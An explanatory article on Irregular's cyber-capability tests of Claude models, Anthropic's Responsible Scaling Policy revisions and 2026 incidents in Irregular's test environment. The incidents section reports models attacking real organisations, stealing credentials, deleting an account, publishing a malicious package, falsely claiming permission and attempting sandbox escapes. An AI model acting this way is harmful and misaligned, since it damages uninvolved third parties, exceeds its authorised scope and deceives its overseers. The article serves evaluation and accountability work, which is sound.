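# Irregular (Pattern Labs) and Anthropic: cyber tests of Claude and the confidential inference whitepaper

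## Irregular, Anthropic and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Irregular is a security company that tests what artificial intelligence models can do in a cyberattack and how well they resist attacks. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company, which was called Pattern Labs until September 2025. Its clients include Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic has used Irregular's tests to help evaluate new versions of Claude since at least February 2025. In June 2025 the two companies also published a whitepaper on how to run a model on somebody's data without exposing the model or the data.

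The company's main product is a platform for running controlled simulations on AI models. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, a statement it published under the new name, lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government as well as Anthropic, and gives its funding as $80 million, led by the investment firms Sequoia and Redpoint. It also mentions a paper on protecting AI models from theft, written with the American research institute RAND. That paper will come up again, because Anthropic's safety policy borrows its vocabulary. (This is a company describing itself to customers and recruits, so the claim to be the "first" lab of its kind needs some salt.)

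A thief would want Anthropic's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, where Anthropic can't monitor it, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card describing the model's capabilities, risks and safety test results. Irregular's results mostly reach the public through these cards. Many of Irregular's tests are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), a format that human hackers have long used for practice and competition. An organiser prepares a system with a weakness and hides a string of text, the flag, where only an intruder could read it. The solver has to find the weakness, work out how to exploit it and retrieve the flag. Grading only requires checking whether the string matches, which makes the format convenient for testing a model hundreds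 of times. The format is also artificial, because the solver knows that there is a way in.

The joint work so far is as follows. The 2025 dates come from Irregular's *Publications* page and are when Irregular announced the work, not when the models were released.

- 25 February 2025: tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two weeks after the company introduced SOLVE, its score for how hard a hacking challenge is.
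- 19 June 2025: the whitepaper on confidential inference.
- 15 July 2025: tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.
- 30 September 2025: tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- July 2026: the incidents in Irregular's test environment, in which tests reached real systems.

This work covers both how Claude could be used to attack computer systems and how Anthropic protects Claude from theft. Both fall under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The original idea was a set of if-then commitments requiring Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. The policy has changed a good deal since. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of versions, and the table shows the most relevant changes.

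| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Introduced capability thresholds; clarified which attackers the security standards cover |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a second weapons threshold; split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the protection against insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; introduced Risk Reports and their external review |
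| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, request reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; let several reviewers divide a report |

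Version 3.4 is the latest known version as of early December 2026.

### Cyberattacks in version 2.2

Most of the joint work in the list dates from the period of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had formal thresholds in two fields, AI research and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use one of these weapons, Anthropic had to apply both parts of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3): a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft of the model's weights. If a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, the company had to apply the ASL-3 Security Standard and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. If Anthropic could not show that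 a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

Anthropic specified no test result that would count as too dangerous for cyberattack capability, and no safeguard that such a result would require. It put this capability on a separate list of abilities that needed investigation, as the only entry. The entry covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by finding new chains of zero-days (software flaws that the defenders don't yet know about), writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic promised to consult experts, run specialised tests before or after release, document any salient results, and consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber skills.

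Its reason was that nobody yet knew where to set the threshold for stricter safeguards, and that the same skills might help defenders enough to make those safeguards unnecessary. The argument is reasonable, since finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. But it meant that even if a Claude model had solved every challenge in Irregular's suite in 2025, the policy's cyber provisions would have required Anthropic to do little more than record the result and keep studying.

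### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Version 2.2 was much more definite about the theft of model weights. To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against theft by most attackers. These included hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use known techniques against many targets. The standard did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, whether through new attack chains or by compromising an insider. It also excluded roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to build attacks on zero-days.

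The standard also required Anthropic to model the threats, control access to the weights, secure its software supply chain, monitor for intruders and bring in independent experts to attack its defences. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its staff in security or closely related work. It also had to document how it would meet the same criteria when a model ran on a partner's machines, which is one of the places where the policy overlaps with the whitepaper's subject.

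The security standard in version 2.2 excludes attackers who can build novel zero-day attacks, and puts the number of non-state attackers with that ability at about ten. The policy's watch list includes the discovery of novel zero-day chains as something a future model might do. If models come to do that well and cheaply, ordinary criminal groups will gain the ability that the standard treats as rare. Results like Irregular's therefore bear on how long the standard's assumptions about attackers stay accurate, though no clause in the policy makes this connection.

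The word "employees" in the list of attackers carried a footnote, and on 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed it. Until then the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From that date Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. The definition matters here, because "sophisticated" has nothing to do with skill. It means anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. A "basic" insider is an employee with neither. So the standard still promised robust controls against the employee who cannot get near the weights, and no longer covered the one who can. (Anthropic did commit to improving these protections as it prepared for higher security levels.)

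Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that the few employees capable of theft do not change the risk much. For the AI research threshold, Anthropic's concern was sabotage by the AI system itself, which generally requires no stolen weights. The second argument seems sound on its own terms, but the first is weaker. Anthropic may well be right that a jailbreak is the more likely route, but a single thief who posted the weights online would give an unguarded model to everyone who downloaded them. The change also drew attention because Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

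### What version 3 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole structure with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the entire industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to doing the second list on its own. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that the old thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, because tests could not settle whether models that came close to them had crossed them.

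Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from the policy's list of risks. The new table lists four: non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same four under slightly different names. Anthropic can still discuss cyber risk in its reports, since the table sets only the minimum they must cover, but it no longer promises even "ongoing assessment."

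The change to weight security was less obvious. Anthropic undertook to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, but it changed its commitments for more capable models. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required, at minimum, security against theft by states. Version 3 makes that level of protection a recommendation for the whole industry, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of five security levels in the RAND report. Anthropic's own plan at that point is to complete ambitious "moonshot" security research projects, log all critical AI development work, and have AI search the logs for threats. It would commit to more in some cases, for example if it had a clear lead over every competitor.

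To show how hard the higher levels are, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that SL5, the top level, is "currently not possible". This is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker one for turning SL4 from a requirement into a recommendation.

Insiders also reappear in Anthropic's recommendations for all frontier developers. At the automated-research threshold, it advises them to show that even malicious employees with maximal access, including the chief executive, could not cause much more harm. Anthropic had removed roughly this group from its own standard nine months earlier.

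The main new obligation is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which comes out with a particular model, a Risk Report covers all the publicly deployed models and some that Anthropic uses only internally. It must explain how the models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards combine into an overall level of risk, and why the benefits justify that risk. The evidence may include evaluations by outside parties "as appropriate", which is where Irregular's results would most naturally fit in the current policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision.

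Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reviewed the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They also noted that the new text weakened future security commitments and removed cyber operations without an explanation. They guessed that Anthropic now thinks such operations are unlikely to be catastrophic, which fits the policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. They later came to see the rewrite more favourably because they preferred openness about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, and they valued the Risk Reports. They still worried that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and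 decides what to redact.

### Outside review, and where Irregular stands

External review is meant to address that worry, but Anthropic must obtain it only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated AI research threshold, and the published version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. Cyber skill is not one of the criteria, so even a high score on Irregular's tests cannot trigger a review by itself.

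Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report and publish their comments. They must be experts in testing for dangerous capabilities, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and have reasons to be candid. Anthropic says a team would not meet the last requirement if, for example, it would have no income or standing if Anthropic and similar companies stopped hiring it.

Versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4 of the policy do not mention Irregular under either of its names, so it has no formal role in them as reviewer, auditor or judge of whether a model has crossed a threshold. It supplies evidence, which Anthropic interprets. Irregular has government work and investors' money, so it may not depend entirely on the laboratories, but if it became a reviewer, selling them testing would put it close to the case that Anthropic warns about. Its closest connection to the policy's text is through RAND's report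 on securing model weights, which version 2.2 cites as guidance and version 3 uses for its security levels.

Groups other than Irregular have done the reviewing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

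Five days later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, puts that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Mandatory review depends on the models a report covers, so the announcement alone doesn't settle whether the next Risk Report will need review.

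## Cyber tests reported in the Claude system cards

Irregular's challenges appear in a series of Claude system cards, starting with the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. That model solved a little over half of the easy challenges in Anthropic's cyber tests. A year later, Anthropic's newest models were solving so many of the challenges that the company could no longer use the tests to track progress.

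### How the tests work

Most of the challenges belong to one of five types:

- Web: find and exploit a weakness in a web application.
- Cryptography: break an encryption scheme that somebody designed or programmed badly.
- Software exploitation ("pwn" in hacker slang): find a bug in a program on a remote server and use it to gain control.
- Reverse engineering: work out what a compiled program does without its source code, and find the weakness in it.
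- Network: explore a group of connected machines and break into several of them.

Anthropic treated network challenges as a main indicator of catastrophic risk because they most closely resemble a real intrusion. It used the web, cryptography and software exploitation challenges to look for smaller risks such as ransomware.

The model works from a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools. It can write and run code and keep several terminal sessions open at once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the public model's safeguards, because a low score from the public model might only mean that it had declined to try. For later models, Anthropic watched for refusals and reported that they had not lowered the scores.

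Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* sets out the rules for scoring difficulty. An assessor who already knows the solution gives separate scores from 0 to 10 for how hard it is to read the code, find the vulnerability and write a working exploit, and for how much specialist knowledge the solver needs. A formula combines the four scores into an overall score close to the highest of them. A challenge that is moderately hard in every respect therefore scores only slightly higher than one that is moderately hard in a single respect.

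| SOLVE score | Band | Who can usually solve it | Anthropic's time estimate, February 2025 | Anthropic's time estimate, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research | Under 3 hours | Under 1.5 hours |
| 4–6.9 | Medium | An experienced researcher | 3–5 hours | 1.5–4 hours |
| 7–8.9 | Hard | An expert | Well over 5 hours | Well over 4 hours |
| 9–10 | Expert | Someone with top skills | None given | None given |

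Anthropic's hour estimates are not very reliable. Anthropic itself called them "very rough" and halved the one for easy challenges within three months, while the bands stayed the same. The SOLVE scores have better support. Irregular compared them with the results of 16 challenges from a 2023 Australian competition with more than 2,000 registered teams. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team did so, both on a logarithmic scale. That is a good result, although Irregular chose the 16 challenges.

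Irregular calls SOLVE a framework for making judgements, not an objective score, and warns that what is hard for a person may not be hard for a model. The published version does not cover network attacks or reverse engineering, but Anthropic sorted those challenges into the same difficulty bands. The difficulty labels are therefore least reliable for the network tests that Anthropic cared about most.

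Anthropic usually reported pass@30, which counts a challenge as solved if the model finds the flag at least once in 30 attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has about a 79% chance of solving the challenge in 30 attempts. One that succeeds 1% of the time still has about a 26% chance, so a challenge counted as solved may be one that the model fails on nearly every attempt.

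This is a reasonable measure for a safety test, since an attacker who can easily retry may need only one success. In a real network, though, 29 failed attempts might alert the defenders. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail all 30 attempts about one time in five.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The main text of Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says only that the company developed the challenges with "expert partners", without naming a security firm. A reference in the card cites Pattern Labs, and Irregular has confirmed that it was the partner.

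| Category | Easy challenges solved | Medium challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 |
| Cryptography | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Software exploitation | 5 of 11 | 0 of 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Network | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Incalmo cyber ranges | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 13 of 23 | 4 of 13 |

The previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), solved 11 easy and 2 medium challenges. Irregular mentions joint assessments of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, which would date the partnership to before February 2025. The older model's scores are consistent with this but don't prove it, since Anthropic could have run the comparison later.

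Anthropic and academics at Carnegie Mellon University, not Irregular, developed the Incalmo ranges. Without these ranges, the totals fall to 12 of 22 easy challenges and 3 of 11 medium ones. The ranges are simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, and Incalmo is a program that turns the model's general instructions into the technical steps of an attack. With Incalmo's help and five attempts at each range, Claude stole all the target data from two of the three networks. Without Incalmo, Claude solved none of the four network challenges. It seems the model could plan an intrusion reasonably well if other software took care of the details.

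Anthropic would move on to hard challenges if the model solved medium challenges, within 30 attempts, in network attacks, software exploitation and at least one other category, or if security experts judged that it made unsophisticated attackers significantly more capable. Claude solved medium challenges in web and cryptography, which met the "one other category" condition. But it solved none of the medium challenges in network attacks or software exploitation, two in each category, and Anthropic didn't run the hard tests.

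The rule saves work if a model that fails at medium difficulty would also fail at hard. But its numerical part depended on four challenges, and testers following it could not discover an unusual strength in one area. For example, Claude had solved two of the three medium cryptography challenges, but nobody tested it on a hard one.

One software exploitation challenge also exposed a weakness in the format. Claude couldn't connect to the server it was supposed to attack, guessed that the server was running on its own machine, and searched the files until it found the flag in plain text. It kept trying to make its exploit work, and when that failed, it submitted the flag it had found. A grader that only compares strings would accept this as a successful attack. Anthropic reviewed some transcripts to catch such cases.

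One internal team wrote up the results, another criticised them, and both sent their findings to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who released the model under ASL-2. The cyber scores were part of the evidence, but the policy set no cyber threshold, and Anthropic was unsure whether help with cyberattacks could be catastrophic.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Three months later, Anthropic included hard challenges from the start. The totals below are the sums of the category scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, again at pass@30.

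| Difficulty | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 23 of 29 | 21 of 29 |
| Medium | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Hard | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Total | 31 of 58 | 25 of 58 |

Opus 4 would have qualified for the hard tests under the earlier rule. It solved medium challenges in network attacks, software exploitation, web and cryptography, and was the first Claude model to solve a network challenge without Incalmo. Sonnet 4 would not have qualified, because it failed every medium challenge in network attacks and software exploitation. Opus 4 also solved the only hard reverse-engineering challenge despite failing both medium ones, so a model that fails medium challenges can still solve a hard one.

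Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* also reports 31 and 25 successes, but out of 48 challenges. Those are success rates of 65% and 52%, compared with 53% and 43% using Anthropic's category totals. Neither company explains the difference.

Anthropic's category scores include challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark that other researchers assembled from four hacking competitions. Anthropic ran 39 of Cybench's 40 challenges, and each model solved 22. At least nine of Opus 4's successes and three of Sonnet 4's must therefore have come from other challenges, but the rest could all be from Cybench. Irregular described the 48 challenges as its own evaluation suite, but its counts of successes match Anthropic's exactly, so its headline result probably includes many challenges that it didn't write. Public challenges are also weaker evidence, because a model may have seen the solutions during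 training.

Irregular's descriptions of individual challenges are more informative than these totals. In one challenge, the model had to find a flaw that exposed a website's private files, then use a PDF page to extract the flag. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded less than 1% of the time. Sonnet 4 usually noticed the flaw but rarely exploited it, while Opus 4 completed the whole attack well over half the time. Each newer model had 30 attempts, so both could easily have got the same credit for that challenge.

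Irregular also recorded some basic mistakes. Sonnet 4 once tried to save a script in a folder that didn't exist. It created the folder, then tried something else without returning to the script. In another test, it searched a network for a server but skipped about 150 of the possible addresses. Both models generally chose suitable tools but had trouble using them or reading the output.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It concluded that neither model had catastrophically risky cyberattack capabilities, so Opus 4's progress in cybersecurity, Irregular's field, did not determine its safety level.

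### Sonnet 4.5 and the end of the useful range

The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes Irregular's part most clearly. Anthropic put 23 challenges in a section called "Irregular challenges", separate from Cybench and the Incalmo ranges. It reported pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt. This measure is much stricter than pass@30, so the scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Sonnet 4.5 did better than previous Claude models, mainly on medium and hard challenges, but scored close to zero on expert ones.

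Anthropic also removed the Incalmo program from the Incalmo ranges and gave the model an ordinary command line. Sonnet 4.5 obtained important data from some of the networks, but neither it nor any earlier model obtained anything from five others. Anthropic considered this a critical gap in the model's ability to carry out an attack mostly on its own.

Irregular similarly judged in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* that the model would give "only limited help to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator", because it failed most of the hard challenges. The model sometimes thought of several solutions, including correct ones, but never tried them. Irregular based its judgment on how the model performed by itself, not on a trial comparing human attackers with and without Claude.

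That matters because an attacker can benefit from a model that only does the routine work. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the company had disrupted an espionage campaign that it believed was state-sponsored and partly automated with AI. Irregular's verdict could still be right about moderately skilled attackers. But success on hard challenges is a poor measure of how much time a model saves a skilled team on easy ones.

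Opus 4.5 averaged 82% on Cybench with one attempt per challenge, compared with 60% for Sonnet 4.5. In September, Sonnet 4.5 needed 30 attempts to get past 80% on a slightly different selection of challenges. The best score in early 2024 was 10%, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. In *A Frontier Fortnight*, published the week after Opus 4.5 came out, Irregular warned that new models were starting to saturate the older tests.

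Some details in the Opus 4.5 card are inconsistent, and parts of the text look like leftovers from the older card. The text lists 15 web challenges and 22 cryptography challenges, but the graph lists 13 and 18. The text also repeats the sentence about a Claude model solving an unassisted network challenge for the first time, though Opus 4 had done that in May.

By February 2026, the tests were no longer useful for telling new models apart. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the model was close to saturating the company's cyber evaluations, as Claude Opus 4.6 had been earlier that month. It repeated its conclusion from the Opus 4.6 card that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". A nearly perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires. Anthropic released both models under ASL-3 and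 promised harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

### Harder tests

Irregular had been working on a replacement. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes a private benchmark that tests whole attacks instead of single tasks. Irregular's staff study a real incident, map the attacker's choices and what each step required, then build a new environment around the same kind of problem. The model might have to get a password from a recording of a meeting, or deceive simulated employees who vary in how suspicious they are. It has to choose between routes, remember which password opens which machine, and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular had found the Claude 4 models weak in roughly these areas.

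The new tests distinguish between models that perform similarly on shorter tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on limited tasks but solved no CyScenarioBench challenges, while Opus 4.6 performed better end to end. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the company's difficulty score to whole operations, which addresses part of the gap in the original version.

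CyScenarioBench still takes place in a simulation. Irregular acknowledges that it can't fully reproduce real defences or human behaviour, and that it measures only coarsely how errors build up over a long attack. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real systems, such as mobile devices and databases, with their normal defences. Nobody plants a weakness or gives the model a hint about where to look, so unlike in a CTF, there may be no way in. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular released a benchmark in late June 2026, which is probably FrontierCyber.

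Better challenges won't help much if the model has too little time to work on them. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, reported that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so the budget limits how long it can work. Anthropic had already written that looser token limits, better supporting software and repeated attempts might reveal abilities that its tests of Sonnet 4.5 had missed. Low scores are therefore less reassuring when the evaluator doesn't report the budget.

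### Who ran the tests

The companies describe Irregular's role differently from one model to the next. Irregular says it was responsible for the "design, implementation and analysis" of its test suite for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Anthropic says it developed the challenges with its partners. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) names Pattern Labs as an evaluation partner and leaves the full report to the firm. For Sonnet 4.5, Irregular says it ran the model several times on each challenge. For Opus 4.5, Irregular mentions only Anthropic's use of SOLVE.

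Anthropic ran most of the Opus 4.5 tests itself. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had run all the tests except where it named an outside tester. The tests that reached real systems in 2026 used Irregular's environment and Anthropic's prompt, according to the company's disclosure, quoted in Willison (2026). Most likely, Irregular supplies challenges and environments, Anthropic runs many of the tests that appear in the cards, and Irregular sometimes runs its own.

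Anthropic lists only US and British government institutes as testers in the third-party assessment sections of the system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Claude 4 models and Opus 4.5. It does not list Irregular there, but by July 2026 it was calling Irregular "one of our third-party evaluation partners". Irregular is a separate company with its own expertise, but it helped create the tests and worked with Anthropic on the results. That makes it less independent than an outside body that chooses its own tests and can publish an unfavourable result without permission.

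Outsiders can't repeat Irregular's private tests. Keeping the challenges secret helps keep them out of models' training data, but it also means readers have to trust the two companies about what the challenges contain and how hard they are. Irregular's announcement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet called the model "responsibly secure", which is a strong conclusion to draw from a few dozen challenges that included no hard ones.

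Anthropic decides what goes into its system cards, and its decision-makers may see higher scores than the public does. It tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from different stages of training. The internal report gave the highest score that any version achieved, while the system card generally gave the released version's scores. Both choices make sense, since reporting the highest score is more cautious and the released version is the one people use.

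## The July 2026 incidents in Irregular's test environment

In 2026, Claude models taking Irregular's tests broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. Neither company noticed until late July, when a disclosure by OpenAI led Anthropic to check.

On 21 July OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents,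 the earliest from April, involving six runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and contacted the three affected organisations. The two that it could reach had not detected the intrusions.

The search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

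### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. For one exercise, Irregular had invented a company whose name nearly matched that of a real company with a live website. In four runs, Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from the simulated company, found the real one and attacked it. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In the most aggressive run it also downloaded users' chat histories and deleted a user's account, which Anthropic did not mention in July. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but continued anyway.

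Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but had then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026.

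The third model was an internal research model. The test environment shut down the model's target after 24 hours, as configured, and the model searched for it online. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of it, and broke into systems that it took for other competitors' targets. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company and declared the company out of scope, and it was the only model to stop for that reason.

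In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software. The model tried to abandon the task seven more times. Between those attempts, it broke into a third party's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information.

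### Why nobody stopped them

Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies, while Fortune (2026) attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Neither company checked the connection properly before the tests or monitored the logs in real time. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so someone who received an alert would have had time to intervene.

Anthropic's prompts made the problem worse. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. A model that believes this and then finds a working connection has reason to think the connection is fake. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied after the model found the connection.

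At least three of the four models had also run out of ways to finish the task as intended. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added option to quit without a penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that this option would have prevented some of the harm.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, Irregular attributed the name clash to "human oversight". The company normally checks that a fictional name is free, but it missed this little-known domain. It also wrote that the issue came from a single test scenario. That fits the Opus 4.7 case, but Anthropic's other incidents involved different scenarios and no confusion over names, and the common factor across all the incidents was the open connection.

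Irregular put the frequency at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic originally counted six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The risk could be much higher for a model that is stuck and online, because the totals probably include many runs in which the model had a working target or no open connection.

Irregular also argued that such cases are hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design. That fairly describes the traffic inside the simulation, but a supposedly offline environment should have almost no outside traffic, so a tester can block it or raise an alarm without judging whether an attack is legitimate. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called this a matter of "basic control measures".

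### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). Anthropic had given the models false information and told them to attack a target. The models used an open connection, pursued only the flag and did not try to copy themselves elsewhere. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public models, which it had switched off for the tests, would have blocked the attacks.

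By September Anthropic had changed its mind about part of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It identified two alignment problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for the sake of the task.

The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly drew that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but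 it went ahead at roughly the same rate. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked during the replayed attack, it usually said the company was real and that it had permission, but when Anthropic asked who had given it, the model always admitted that nobody had. In the unmodified replays, the model acted against the real site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented this incident, which supports Anthropic's original view.

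These experiments have limits. Anthropic replayed only parts of each run, so the model may have continued a course it had already begun. Other AI models graded most of the answers. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the models' internal activity but considered those results weak.

A separate case makes it harder to blame the incidents entirely on the false statement about internet access. In late July the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access during its own cyber tests. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt named the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but gave no rules for using the open internet. Mythos 5 still targeted real people. The institute's report, quoted by Willison, describes the model creating a second online identity to vouch for its malicious code.

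An isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents in Irregular's tests, so each depended on the operational failure. That failure does not explain why a model that had identified a real company kept attacking it. The security firm Sophos made a related criticism, that authorising a model to attack one target does not confine it to that target.

### Are newer models more careful?

Anthropic noted in July that only the newest of the three models had stopped, but warned that three uncontrolled cases could not establish a trend. This caution was justified, because when Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where the model had stopped, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

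Anthropic then used an automated tester to test its models in simulations of the problem. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. The others were ordinary programming tasks that the model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, hacking exercise | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
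|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

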